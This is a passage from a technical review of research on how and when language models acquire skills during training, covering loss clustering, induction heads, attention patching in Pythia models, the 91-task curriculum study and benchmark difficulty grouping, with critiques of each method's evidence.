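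They also applied POLCA to a 40-million-parameter model they had trained on Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one cluster they could describe with a simple grammatical label. One cluster contained "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

In another case, when the projected loss fell for one cluster, it tended to rise for a second, though the falls were generally larger than the rises. One cluster contained noun phrases that rename something just mentioned, like "the capital of France" in "Paris, the capital of France, is large". The other contained similar noun phrases with a different role, such as items in a list. Perhaps the model was learning to tell the two constructions apart, and for a time got better at one while getting worse at the other. The ordinary loss on both clusters stayed smooth.

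The labels came from a program that tags parts of speech, and the researchers refined them by reading the ten examples closest to the center of each cluster. This procedure can find grammatical patterns but would miss a skill such as recalling a date, unless it happened to match a pattern in the parts of speech.

### Other methods, models and seeds

If these clusters are real units, other reasonable methods should find them too. Kangaslahti and colleagues repeated the addition test with random directions and still found a cluster with 90% carries. Carrying therefore seems to be a real distinction in how the model learned, but it isn't tied to one special direction. The hidden breakthroughs were less robust. With random directions, the share of clusters with one fell from 36% to 3%, so the number of breakthroughs found depends heavily on which directions researchers use.

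Michaud and colleagues also tried their gradient method on a second model, trained on simple children's stories. The clusters included predicting "time" after "Once upon a" and predicting the comma after phrases like "A few moments later". The clusters were again sensible, but the text differed too much from the first model's to show whether the two models share the same units.

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, compared models more directly. They made many small random changes to a trained model's weights and measured how the behaviour of each attention head varied with the loss on a token. They then grouped tokens that produced similar patterns across the heads. In the 14-million-parameter Pythia model, 780,000 tokens gave 510 clusters. Asterisks used for multiplication fell into a different cluster from those used to format text. Different variable names after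 a multiplication sign shared a cluster.

Tokens from the same cluster also stayed close together when Gordon and colleagues repeated the measurements on larger Pythia models, up to 1.4 billion parameters. But when they searched the larger models for clusters from scratch, they found only 241 to 358, although the quantization hypothesis implies there should be more than 510. Gordon and colleagues suggest that the measurements are noisier in larger models, which is plausible, but it means the number of clusters can't be taken as the number of skills.

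They also compared their clusters with the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe another model's internal activity using a few features at a time. Of the 510 clusters, 259 had a matching feature. The two methods overlap considerably, although the features came from a different Pythia model and a token can have several features but only one cluster.

The skills recovered also depend on the size of the pieces that researchers compare. *Gradient Atoms* (2026) describes a search for patterns in the gradients of whole training examples. The clearest patterns were types of task, such as short factual questions, grammar correction and simple arithmetic. Arithmetic was therefore a single skill in this search, whereas POLCA separated carrying from the rest of addition. Only 5 of the 500 patterns scored above 0.5 for coherence, and 457 scored below 0.1.

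The methods differ in what they divide and in the choices that affect the number of units:

| Source | Material | Units | Choices that affect the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michaud and colleagues | 10,000 tokens | 400 in the published examples | Number of clusters |
| Kangaslahti and colleagues | 12,600 Wikipedia tokens | A separate set for each direction | Directions and minimum cluster size |
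| Gordon and colleagues | 780,000 tokens | 510 | How well separated a cluster must be |
| Minniti and colleagues | Numbers written as words | 13, or 22 in a finer analysis | When to stop adding units |

There is less evidence on random seeds. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) applies measurements like those of Gordon and colleagues to four models trained with different seeds. The large-scale arrangement of the tokens was very similar across the models, with some differences that the researchers did not explain. This similarity doesn't guarantee that the models have the same few hundred clusters. Minniti and colleagues say that the stability of their units across runs still needs to be checked on less structured tasks.

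Researchers could check whether two models produce the same clusters by giving both models the same tokens and counting how often a pair of tokens that shares a cluster in one model also shares a cluster in the other. They couldn't compare the POLCA directions directly, because corresponding parameters may serve different purposes in two runs with different seeds.

### When a jump counts as a capability

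A model's projected loss can fall without the model gaining a capability. In the made-up example above, the token's loss along direction A fell by 0.9 in the second period, but the probability the model gave to the token hardly changed, so a user would have noticed no difference. On Harding and Sharadin's definition, the model has gained a capability only if it would now reliably succeed at something when it tried, and that depends on its whole output.

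The carrying cluster comes closer to counting as a capability, because people can test carrying separately. If the model started getting sums with carries right at about the time the projected loss dropped, that would be evidence of a capability. The evidence would be stronger if undoing the finished model's movement along the direction used for the projection made it fail on sums with carries but not on other sums. Baherwani and colleagues use causal tests in their work on attention heads.

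These methods also describe skills that a model has already learned, while a forecaster wants to know which ones it will learn next. Michaud and colleagues excluded the tokens their model couldn't predict well, and POLCA needs a record of the training run. A forecaster could instead use a large model to cluster the tokens that smaller models get wrong, estimate how often each cluster occurs in the training text, and predict the order in which a new series of models will learn them. This would test the theory better than the slope of the cluster sizes does, because the prediction could turn out to be wrong.

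Even a successful forecast of this kind would predict only very small skills, such as closing a quotation or carrying a 1 when adding. Finding a software vulnerability would presumably require a great many of these skills, and nobody knows which ones or how they combine.

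## Attention patterns in Pythia models: the circuit as the unit

Grouping tokens by their losses or gradients suggests that a model has learned something, but doesn't show what changed inside it. Other researchers look for the circuit behind an ability and ask when it forms. Much of this work concerns attention heads, because their behaviour shows fairly directly which earlier tokens a model is using.

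At each position in a text, an attention head gives a weight to that position and to every earlier one. The weights add up to 1, and the head brings in information from each position in proportion to its weight. The weights across the whole text make up the head's attention pattern. Early in training, many heads spread their weights roughly evenly. Later, a head may put nearly all its weight on one token, such as the previous one.

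### Induction heads

The best-known circuit that forms during training is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has appeared before. Suppose a text mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again. Two heads in different layers work together to predict "Dursley":

1. The earlier head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "Dursley" also records that "Mrs" came before it.
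2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head puts most of its weight on the position that records an earlier "Mrs".
3. The induction head copies "Dursley" from that position and raises its probability.

This works for any pair of tokens, so researchers can detect induction heads by giving a model a random sequence twice.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 models through training. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed level. Induction heads formed in the same period. Emergence here means a sharp rise during a training run, which was large enough to cause a visible bump in the overall loss. The models also got worse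 at predicting some tokens. For example, when "Mrs Potter" first appeared in a passage about the Dursleys, the loss on "Potter" went up because the models now predicted "Dursley".

Models with one layer can't combine two heads in this way, and they showed little in-context learning. When Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that a single head could also use the previous token, one-layer models learned in context. Removing induction heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was only that induction heads formed at the same time as in-context learning improved, sometimes with just 15 checkpoints to compare. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that a third change, such as learning to combine layers, might have caused both.

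The result also depends on what "in-context learning" means. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tested whether 12 models could do a task after seeing ten examples of it. This ability depended mainly on function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. In models with over 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little harm as removing random heads, as long as the main function-vector heads remained. On the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, induction heads mattered more in all but the smallest models. A forecast based on induction heads could therefore be right about one kind of in-context learning and wrong about the other.

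### Four prompts and fifty training runs

Baherwani and colleagues studied Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. They could use ten random seeds at each size because *PolyPythias* (2025) had added 45 training runs to the original five. They tested four tasks:

- **Copying:** the model sees a string, then the same string without its last token, and has to supply that token.
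- **In-context repetition:** the model has to complete "atten" with "tion" after seeing the whole word earlier.
- **Pattern completion:** the model has to continue a numbered list.
- **Indirect object identification:** after a sentence such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", the model has to supply "Mary".

They used a single prompt for each main task. To find when the right token first became a model's most likely next token, they searched the saved checkpoints by repeatedly halving the range. This works only if a model keeps the ability once it gains it, which they checked.

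The same capability appeared at very different times in models that differed only in their seed. Some of the smaller models never learned to copy, while all ten at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did. Larger models learned the tasks earlier on average. These results extend Zhao and colleagues' work on seeds by showing that chance affects when a capability appears as well as whether it does. Ten runs leave a lot of uncertainty, since even if each run had only a 74% chance of learning to copy, all ten would still succeed about 5% of the time.

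The probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. Baherwani and colleagues argue that this jump rebuts the mirage argument, because probability is a continuous measure. But probability can jump even when loss falls steadily. If the loss on a token goes from 8 to 6, 4, 2 and 0, the probability goes from 0.03% to 0.25%, 1.8%, 14% and 100%. A graph of the loss would therefore be a better test of the mirage argument.

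The spacing of the checkpoints also limits how precisely we can tell how long the jump took. Pythia's developers saved models at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every 1,000 steps until step 143,000. According to figures in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026), 1,000 steps cover about 2.1 billion tokens, almost as many as the whole period in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form. A rise between two checkpoints that far apart might have taken one step or nearly a thousand.

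### Patching attention into an earlier checkpoint

Baherwani and colleagues then tested whether attention patterns caused the jump. They compared the first checkpoint with the capability to the one before it, using the same prompt:

1. Run the later model and record the attention pattern of one head.
2. Run the earlier model, but replace that head's pattern with the recorded one. Everything else, including the information the head carries, still comes from the earlier model.
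3. Measure how much the probability of the right token rises.
4. Repeat this for every head, rank the heads by the size of the rise, and patch the top 16 together.

Baherwani and colleagues report that patching these heads recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints, though they show the gain in graphs and don't give a percentage. Patching fewer heads recovered less. In the copying task, one head had learned to attend to the previous token and another to find the token to copy, and the model needed both. In the sentence about Mary and John, one head had moved most of its attention weight from "John" to "Mary".

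This is better evidence than the timing alone, because the earlier model could give the answer once it had the right patterns. It must already have been able to use the information those heads brought in. But the researchers picked the 16 heads because each one raised the probability on that same prompt, so patching them together should be expected to produce some gain. The test also goes back only one checkpoint, and a much earlier model might lack other things it needs.

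Baherwani and colleagues chose the number 16. By Yin and Steinhardt's head counts, that is a third of the heads in the 70-million-parameter model but only 4% of those in the 410-million-parameter one. Baherwani and colleagues also left out attention sinks, which are heads that put much of their weight on the first token regardless of the text, by discarding any head whose weight on the first token rose at every position between the two checkpoints. Many of the heads with the largest effects were attention sinks, especially early in training. Excluding them made the circuit easier to interpret but left out part of what changed.

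### Learning a linear map one row at a time

No one knows the ideal attention pattern for ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues also made a task with a known ideal pattern. Each example has 16 random bits followed by 16 output bits, and each output bit is the parity of three of the random bits. A table called a sparse linear map records which three, with one row for each output. The model receives only the bits and has to learn these connections from them.

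The transformer in this experiment had one layer and eight heads. Its total loss stayed level for long periods and then dropped sharply, and each drop coincided with the model learning one row. In the most closely examined drop, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, two heads went from attending roughly evenly to attending to the three inputs for a single row. So even in this simple task, learning one skill could involve two heads.

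The model learned the rows in different orders with different seeds. In multitask sparse parity, networks tend to learn the most common subtasks first. Here every example tests all 16 rows, so frequency can't explain the order. A forecaster might be able to predict how many rows a model will have learned by a certain step, but not which ones.

To check that finding the pattern was the hard part, Baherwani and colleagues raised the attention scores on the correct inputs during training. The model then learned the whole map smoothly and almost at once. When each output depended on eight inputs, the model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without this help but learned the task in under 1,000 steps with it. One likely reason for the slow progress without help is that there are 12,870 ways to choose 8 inputs from 16, compared with 560 ways to choose 3.

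Adding heads made the task easier, perhaps because each head gives the model another chance to find a pattern, but adding layers made it harder. Models with 8 or 12 layers failed to learn the linear map in 10,000 steps. In a second task, where models had to infer a rule from a sequence of states, extra layers helped. So parameter count alone wouldn't predict success on either task. An MLP-Mixer, a network that combines positions using fixed learned weights instead of attention, learned the linear map about ten times faster than the transformer but did worse on the second task.

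These experiments explain how a model might learn suddenly, but their attention patterns depend on fixed positions, whereas an induction head has to find a matching token wherever it occurs. Baherwani and colleagues say that patterns like the induction head's may behave differently, and that their Pythia results cover only simple abilities in models below 1 billion parameters.

### Counting circuits

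The linear map has 16 rows because the researchers put them there. In a language model, the number of circuits depends on what counts as the same circuit. Baherwani and colleagues looked for the top 16 heads on several copying prompts in the 410-million-parameter model. They did this for seven seeds that could solve all the prompts:

| Seed | Heads shared by two prompts | Shared heads expected by chance |
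|---|---|---|
| Default | 10 of 16 | About 2 |
| Average of seven | 6 of 16 | About 1 or 2 |
| Seed 9 | 2 of 16 | About 1 or 2 |

They consider this a high overlap, and it is usually well above chance. But on average, most of the 16 heads differed between two prompts for the same task. They suggest the model might have one circuit that copies and others that recognise when to copy. If so, the copying circuit could form at one time while the ability appeared at different times on different prompts. That would explain why emergence times varied, but they haven't shown that these separate circuits exist.

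Different tasks can also share a circuit. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compares indirect object identification with a task about the colours of objects and finds that their circuits share about 78% of their heads. The two studies select heads differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a forecaster can't assume each task has its own circuit. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) points out in a review of such studies that sharing isn't guaranteed either.

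A circuit can also change while the ability stays the same. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied how models choose "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". They tested ten seeds of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model and one model with 1 billion parameters. At step 512, every model got less than 2% of the sentence pairs right. By step 2,000, the median score for the ten seeds was 96.9%, and at the end of training it was 91.7%.

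Despite these fairly steady scores, no model had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and at the end. In the larger model, two heads in layer 15 contributed the most early on, but by step 18,000 a head in layer 13 was the most important. The number of neurons needed for the task also generally fell. Xu found a similar turnover in induction heads. In three models with about 1 billion active parameters, only about a third of the heads in either the early or the final circuit were in both.

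One could instead define a circuit by its procedure, such as carrying information about the subject to the verb, and allow different heads to carry it out. Yao and colleagues cite earlier work by Tigges and others, which found that the procedure stayed the same while the components changed. Defining a circuit this way makes it easier to recognise in another model, but researchers must then decide how similar two procedures have to be to count as one.

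An attention pattern isn't always a reliable sign of what a head does. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) reports tests on heads that become attention sinks in OLMo, another openly available model. Removing these heads after 1,000 training steps sharply reduced accuracy, although their attention patterns had not yet formed. The paper reports the opposite in Pythia at step 512, where a pattern was present without the function. A forecaster who uses the pattern to judge when a circuit starts working could therefore pick a date that is too early or too late.

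### Whether skills have separate parts

If each skill had its own neurons and heads, researchers could remove one skill without affecting the rest. The 2025 follow-up by Michaud and colleagues tested this on small networks that had learned two composite parity tasks, each built from three simpler ones. The researchers removed the neurons that mattered least to the first composite task, then briefly retrained the network on that task. After removing as many neurons as they could without losing the first task, they could often still recover some ability on the second. The entanglement between the two tasks varied greatly with the random seed, and in some networks the second task disappeared.

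Michaud and colleagues found something similar in Llama-3.2-1B, a language model they tried to reduce to a specialist in Python code. After some retraining, removing random components worked about as well as removing those that seemed least relevant to Python. This suggests that the model's knowledge of Python isn't confined to a few components. However, they used a simple method for choosing what to remove, and a better one might separate the skills more cleanly.

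Further training can also make skills that overlap by default more separate. Michaud and colleagues trained the parity networks further on the first task, with a penalty that pushed whole groups of weights towards zero. They could then remove more neurons, and they could no longer recover the second task. So whether skills use separate parts of a network may depend on how the network is trained, rather than being fixed by the skills themselves.

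Nam and colleagues suggest that skills could also be separate in time. In their account of sparse parity, networks learn common skills so much faster than rare ones that the stages of learning hardly interact. The skills could then share neurons and still be learned one at a time. This explanation is partly speculative, but it matters for forecasting because predicting when a skill will appear requires separate stages of learning, but not separate neurons. It is harder to apply to the linear map, whose rows are all equally common.

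### Predicting when a circuit will form

There is already a formula for predicting when induction heads form. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted it to models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters:

training steps = e^13.26 ÷ (B^0.37 × C^0.62),

where B is the number of sequences in each training step and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. Doubling the sequence length reduces the number of steps by about 35%, and doubling the number of sequences reduces it by about 23%. With 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, which matches Pythia's 2.1 million tokens per step, the formula gives about 390 steps. That isn't an independent test, because the researchers' data included Pythia models.

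The predicted and observed numbers of training tokens had a correlation of 0.986, but this may overstate the formula's accuracy. Both numbers are steps multiplied by B × C, which ranged from about 500 to 2 million. That wide range would produce a strong correlation even if the predicted steps were only roughly right.

Aoyama and colleagues found that model size made no significant difference, whereas larger models in Baherwani and colleagues' tests learned their tasks earlier on average. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the formula predicts when the attention pattern starts to form, and a model may need more training after that before the right token becomes its most likely answer. In an example Aoyama and colleagues plotted, accuracy rose slightly later than the pattern did.

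The formula also assumes that copying helps predict the training text. Induction heads didn't form when Aoyama and colleagues trained models on sequences of 16 tokens or fewer, which contain few repeated pairs. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes training that gave models no credit for predictions that copying would get right. The usual sharp rise didn't occur, though a weaker form of the pattern remained.

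For other circuits, a forecaster could train several small models with different seeds, record how often and when each pattern forms, and estimate the chance that the next run will have it. The small models would need to use the same training method as that run. In a small trial with four seeds, Baherwani and colleagues trained models on artificial sequences before ordinary text. In-context repetition tended to appear earlier, but pattern completion did not consistently do so.

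A developer could also watch for a known pattern during training. This would give an early warning only if the pattern formed before the ability, and Baherwani and colleagues found that both appeared between the same two checkpoints. More frequent checkpoints might show that the pattern forms early enough to give a warning. But for an ability that no model has yet, researchers can't use patching to find which heads to watch, because they have no later checkpoint from which to take the attention patterns.

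## Ninety-one small tasks: skills defined by the experimenter

Researchers can start from behaviour instead of circuits. They choose a list of skills, test for each one throughout training, and see whether different models learn them in the same order. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (April 2026), Emmy Liu and colleagues did this with 91 small tasks. Their implicit curriculum hypothesis is that models learn skills in a stable order, with skills that combine simpler ones coming later, even though nobody arranges the training text to teach them in that order.

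### The tasks and the models

The 53 simple tasks include copying a string, forming a plural, translating a word into French, naming a country's capital and doing short calculations. The researchers made 38 composite tasks by chaining simple operations. One asks for a verb's gerund in capitals, so "run" becomes "RUNNING". Another asks for an English translation written backwards, so "hola" becomes "olleh". Unlike quanta found by clustering, the composites have known steps, because the researchers built them.

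The prompt shows worked examples, and only an exactly right answer counts. Three of the logic tasks have only 12 true-or-false questions each. A model guessing at random would get at least 10 right, enough to pass an 80% threshold, about 2% of the time. If its guesses were independent across 20 checkpoints, it would have about a one-in-three chance of passing at least once.

Emmy Liu and colleagues describe nine models from four families:

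- **OLMo-2:** 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters
- **OLMo-3:** 7 billion
- **LLM360:** Amber and Crystal, with 7 billion each, one trained mostly on ordinary language and the other with more code
- **Pythia:** 410 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion

They took about 20 checkpoints from each model's training, up to the first trillion tokens, and report a spacing of roughly 20 billion tokens. Twenty evenly spaced checkpoints over a trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart, so the reported spacing fits Pythia, which was trained on 300 billion tokens, better than the other models. Either spacing is coarse, since induction heads form within about the first 5 billion tokens. All the tasks that a model learns before its first checkpoint get the same date.

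### A similar order in different models

Emergence here means that a model's score on a task first passes a fixed level during a training run (80% in the main analysis). Copying emerged first, followed by simple string operations, finding facts in a passage and working out whom a pronoun refers to. Logic and simple world knowledge came later, and multistep arithmetic and harder reasoning came last.

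To compare two models, the researchers ranked the tasks by when each model learned them and calculated the Spearman correlation between the rankings. The correlation is 1 if the orders are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Across all pairs of models, it averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. It was 0.87 for Amber and Crystal, despite their different training data.

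The main table of correlations covers ten models, which make 45 pairs, but the appendix covers nine, which make 36. Leaving out the tenth model, Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters, only changes the mean correlation from 0.81 to 0.82, and the range stays the same. The appendix also uses 93 to 107 tasks for each pair, more than the 91 that the researchers describe.

Some of the agreement comes from tasks that models never learned. The researchers ranked every task that hadn't emerged by the end of training as tied for last. Twelve of the composites end by reversing a word, and scores on those usually stayed at zero. If two models failed to learn the same 12 of the 91 tasks and learned the other 79 in unrelated orders, their correlation would still be about 0.34. With 30 unlearned tasks in common, it would be 0.69. But lowering the threshold to 50% should leave fewer tasks tied for last, and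 the mean correlation then rises to 0.86, so the models probably agree on the other tasks too.

This order is more stable than the order in which Baherwani and colleagues' models learned the rows of a linear map. Those rows were all equally common and equally hard, while these tasks range from copying a string to three-step arithmetic. *Logic Before Language* (2026) describes skill learning as broadly consistent across random seeds, model families and training mixtures. Emmy Liu and colleagues used a single run of each model, so their results support consistency across families and mixtures but not across seeds.

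### A fixed score or a share of the model's best

The agreement depends on the definition of emergence. The researchers also tried a relative threshold, under which a task emerges when a model reaches a certain fraction of its own best score on that task. An invented example shows how changing the threshold can change the order in which tasks emerge. The last two columns give the checkpoint at which each task emerges under each rule.

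| Model and task | Score at checkpoints 1 to 4 | Passes 50% | Reaches half its best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, plurals | 20, 60, 80, 90% | 2 | 2 |
| Weak model, capital cities | 10, 30, 55, 80% | 3 | 3 |
| Weak model, arithmetic | 6, 8, 9, 10% | Never | 1 |
| Strong model, plurals | 60, 85, 95, 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Strong model, capital cities | 30, 60, 80, 90% | 2 | 2 |
| Strong model, arithmetic | 10, 20, 60, 90% | 3 | 3 |

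With the fixed threshold, both models learn plurals first, then capital cities, then arithmetic, so the correlation is 1. With the relative threshold, arithmetic comes first in the weak model, which never gets more than one sum in ten right, and the correlation falls to −0.5.

In the real data, the mean correlation was 0.53 when emergence meant reaching half the model's best score, and 0.50 when it meant reaching 80% of it. For Pythia-1.4B and the largest OLMo-2, the correlation was 0.72 with a fixed threshold of 50% but 0.09 with a relative one. The correlation between the two smallest Pythia models was still high, at 0.87, perhaps because their best scores were similar.

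Emmy Liu and colleagues suggest that a weak model can pass a relative threshold early while still being bad at the task, as in the example. Any model that scores above zero must at some point reach half its own best score, so they can't be right that a strong model may never pass the threshold. They prefer fixed thresholds because these may mark when a circuit for the task starts to work. That is plausible, but they didn't look for the circuits.

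A fixed threshold also mixes how early a score starts to rise with how high it eventually gets. If some tasks are easier for every model, they will tend to pass 80% sooner, even if all the scores start rising at the same time. This doesn't matter much for predicting which task a model will be able to do next, but it does matter for finding out when the learning happens.

### Composites that come before their parts

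The hypothesis also implies that a model shouldn't learn a composite before its parts. This held in 54 of 76 cases, or 71%. In 19 cases the composite emerged before one of its parts (a weak inversion), and in 3 it emerged before both (a strong inversion). Emmy Liu and colleagues don't explain how they get 76 cases from 38 composites.

If a composite and its two parts emerged in random order with no ties, the composite would come last in a third of cases, or about 25 out of 76. The result is well above that, but ties and composites that a model never learns also count as the expected order. If the 12 reversal composites account for a proportional 24 of the 76 cases, the expected order holds in 30 of the other 52, or 58%.

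An inversion means that the model didn't need the part in the form the researchers tested. All three strong inversions involve the first-letter task. In the example listed for that task, the model gets the sentence "the cat went up the tree" and has to answer "t". The composites require the first letter of a single word, which may be easier. The capital-letter test has the opposite problem. It covers only the 26 single letters, while the composites require whole words in capitals, so a model could pass the test and still be unable to write "RUNNING".

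A model may also get the answer without going through the listed steps. One composite task is to reverse "Afghanistan" and give the first letter of the result. The answer, "n", is the last letter of the original word, so the model doesn't need to be able to reverse words.

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, looked for intermediate steps inside the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3. When the model was asked for the Spanish translation of a word's opposite, they could detect the English opposite in its internal state before the Spanish word appeared. When it was asked for the birth year of a film's director, they found no sign of the director, even though the answers were correct. Their main method could miss information that the model stores in another form, but a second method gave similar results. A model can therefore solve two tasks with the same structure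 in different ways.

Learning the parts before the composite doesn't prove that a model builds the composite from them. Composites are usually harder, so they would tend to come later even if the model learned them separately. The 16-bit parity experiment gave much stronger evidence of dependence, because no network learned the composite without the basic subtasks.

### Predicting a learning curve from function vectors

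The last part of the hypothesis is that tasks with similar representations inside the model have similar learning curves. To measure similarity, the researchers used a method based on function vectors, which are lists of numbers. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) computed a task's vector by averaging the output of each function-vector head over many prompts for that task, then adding the averages together. Adding a task's vector to GPT-J's internal state on prompts with no examples raised the model's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%.

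Emmy Liu and colleagues took their vectors from selected heads for only one of nine models. For the other eight, they averaged the model's whole internal state at one layer. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) treats this second kind, called task vectors, as a separate account of how models represent tasks. Todd and colleagues tried a similar average of the whole state, and it raised GPT-J's accuracy without examples only to 9.5%. They also found that function vectors often contain information about the likely answers. Two tasks could therefore have similar vectors because both require Spanish words, even if the model does them differently.

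To predict the curve for a composite task, the researchers left it out and used the curves of the other tasks:

1. They measured how similar each pair of tasks was with exp(−d² ÷ 2σ²), where d is the distance between their vectors and σ is a constant.
2. They used these similarities to give each remaining task a weight, by a method called kernel ridge regression.
3. At each point in training, they multiplied the other tasks' scores by their weights and added up the results.

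If one task had a weight of 0.6 and a score of 50%, another had a weight of 0.4 and a score of 20%, and the rest had weights of zero, the prediction would be 38%. The weights stay the same throughout training.

They tested this on the 26 composites that don't end in a reversal. The average R² for each model was between 0.68 and 0.84. R² here is the squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves, which ignores differences in level. If the true scores were 0, 30, 60 and 90% and the predictions were 0, 10, 20 and 30%, R² would be 1 even though the average error was 30 percentage points. The mean absolute error is more informative, and it ranged from 7 to 20 points.

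When the researchers predicted from simple tasks alone, the error rose for all nine models, by an average of 13.5 points (from about 11 to 24). Average R² fell only from 0.75 to 0.69, and R² rose for two models. The simple tasks thus predicted the shape of a composite's curve fairly well but its level poorly. Emmy Liu and colleagues conclude that composites share something that their listed parts don't capture.

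Another possible reason is that many composites are almost the same as each other. English-to-Spanish in capitals closely resembles English-to-French in capitals, and removing all the composites removes these near-duplicates. A stricter test would leave out a whole family of composites at once, such as everything in capitals. The researchers also chose the layer for each model partly by how well the composites' vectors could be rebuilt from those of their parts, which may have made the simple tasks look more useful than they are.

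This method can fill in a missing curve but can't forecast a future one, because predicting a composite's score after 500 billion tokens requires the other tasks' scores at that point. It also builds each vector from prompts the model answers correctly, so it can't work on a task the model always fails.

### Whether knowing the parts is enough

Many researchers hope to predict complex abilities by breaking them into simpler ones. According to *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), progress on an ability would be predictable if it could be validly broken down into skills that improve predictably. Like Barak, the paper expresses doubt that anyone will have an accurate decomposition for many of the abilities that matter.

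Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, give a simple formula for the ideal case. Suppose an ability needs n independent skills, and a model has a chance p of learning each one in any time step and never forgets it. The chance that it has learned them all after t steps is

(1 − (1 − p)^t)^n.

With p = 0.1 and n = 6, the chance of having a given skill rises from 65% after 10 steps to 96% after 30, while the chance of having all six rises from 8% to 77%. As with the exercise of ten sums, the chance of having all six rises steeply but can be predicted from the chances of having each skill.

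Okawa and colleagues observed a similar pattern in a small image generator that learned shape, size and colour. It could produce small blue triangles, which weren't in its training data, only after it learned to control colour, late in training. But they scored each image by multiplying the probabilities that its shape, size and colour were right, so the scoring rule accounts for part of the sudden rise in the score.

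Language models often fail to combine skills they already have. Khandelwal and Pavlick tested models on two-step tasks and looked only at examples where the model got each step right separately. Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters still failed to do both steps together in 20% to 100% of these examples, depending on the task. Across tasks, its success on the combined steps did not correlate with its success on the separate steps.

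A forecaster could allow for this by adding another factor:

composite score = share of examples with every step right × c,

where c is the chance that the model then gets the composite right. If a model gets every step right on 72% of examples and c is 0.6, it should score about 43%. This still leaves out composites that the model solves directly without being able to do the steps. And c has to be measured for each composite, since it ranged from 0 to 0.8 in the model above.

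It may not be possible to extrapolate c from small models either. On four of the tasks, the failure rate on examples where the model got every step right fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3, with 1 billion parameters, to 39% for the largest, with 405 billion. But the rate didn't improve between 70 billion and 405 billion, so extending the earlier trend would have produced too optimistic a forecast. Models that can reason before answering did better, although Khandelwal and Pavlick couldn't establish why. OpenAI's o4-mini failed 18% of the time, compared with 49% for GPT-4o.

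Emmy Liu and colleagues don't claim that their simple tasks are the smallest units a model uses. The French translation task, for example, covers 173 words, and a model could pass the 80% threshold while missing 34 of them. They propose using the tasks to check whether a new model is ahead of or behind schedule. The tasks don't have to match anything inside the model for this, but the developer needs to know when each skill appeared in earlier runs, as well as the order, because two models can learn the same skills in the same order at very different speeds.

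## Groups of test questions with similar difficulty

The questions in a large benchmark are rarely all equally hard. A single learning curve doesn't account for these differences, which can make a forecast inaccurate. Some forecasters divide the benchmark into groups of questions that models find about equally hard and extrapolate each group separately. Others estimate the difficulty of every question and calculate the benchmark score from those estimates.

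### Why average loss gives the wrong accuracy

Suppose a benchmark has two items, and a model's loss on the right answer is 0.5 for one and 3.5 for the other. The model's chance of giving the right answer is e^−0.5, or 60.7%, on the first item and e^−3.5, or 3.0%, on the second, so its average accuracy is 31.8%. A forecaster who knew only the average loss of 2 would predict an accuracy of e^−2, or 13.5%.

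The size of the error depends on how much the losses vary. Let μ be the average loss, and write the loss on one item as μ + x. The chance of a right answer is then

e^−(μ+x) = e^−μ × e^−x ≈ e^−μ × (1 − x + x²/2).

Across all the items, x averages zero and x² averages the variance of the losses, σ². So

average accuracy ≈ e^−μ × (1 + σ²/2).

In the example σ² is 2.25, so the approximation gives 28.8%. The remaining 3 points come from terms it leaves out. If the two losses were 1.8 and 2.2, the average would still be 2, but the true accuracy would be 13.8%, close to the simple prediction of 13.5%. Grouping items of similar difficulty therefore makes the simple prediction more accurate.

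The error changes as models improve, so a forecaster can't correct it by multiplying every prediction by the same number. If a larger model halves both losses in the first example, the prediction from average loss rises 2.7-fold, from 13.5% to 36.8%, but the true accuracy rises only 1.5-fold, from 31.8% to 47.6%.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, use this averaging problem to justify grouping test questions, but their published correction is wrong. They add σ²/(2μ) to e^−μ, where σ² and μ are the variance and mean of the losses. In the example, this gives an accuracy of 70%, more than twice the true value.

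The paper's appendix shows how the mistake arose. It proves that the average of a set of positive numbers exceeds their geometric mean by roughly their variance divided by twice their average. For the success probabilities, 60.7% and 3.0%, this gives a reasonable estimate of their average, 26.6%. But the proof then uses the variance and mean of the losses instead of those of the probabilities.

The mistake doesn't affect the paper's forecasts, because the fitted curve leaves out the correction. It does affect the paper's rule for when a group is similar enough, which requires σ² to be small compared with μ². Two questions with losses of 8.5 and 11.5 would easily pass, but their average accuracy, though tiny, would be 2.35 times the figure predicted from their average loss.

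### How often whole-benchmark forecasts fail

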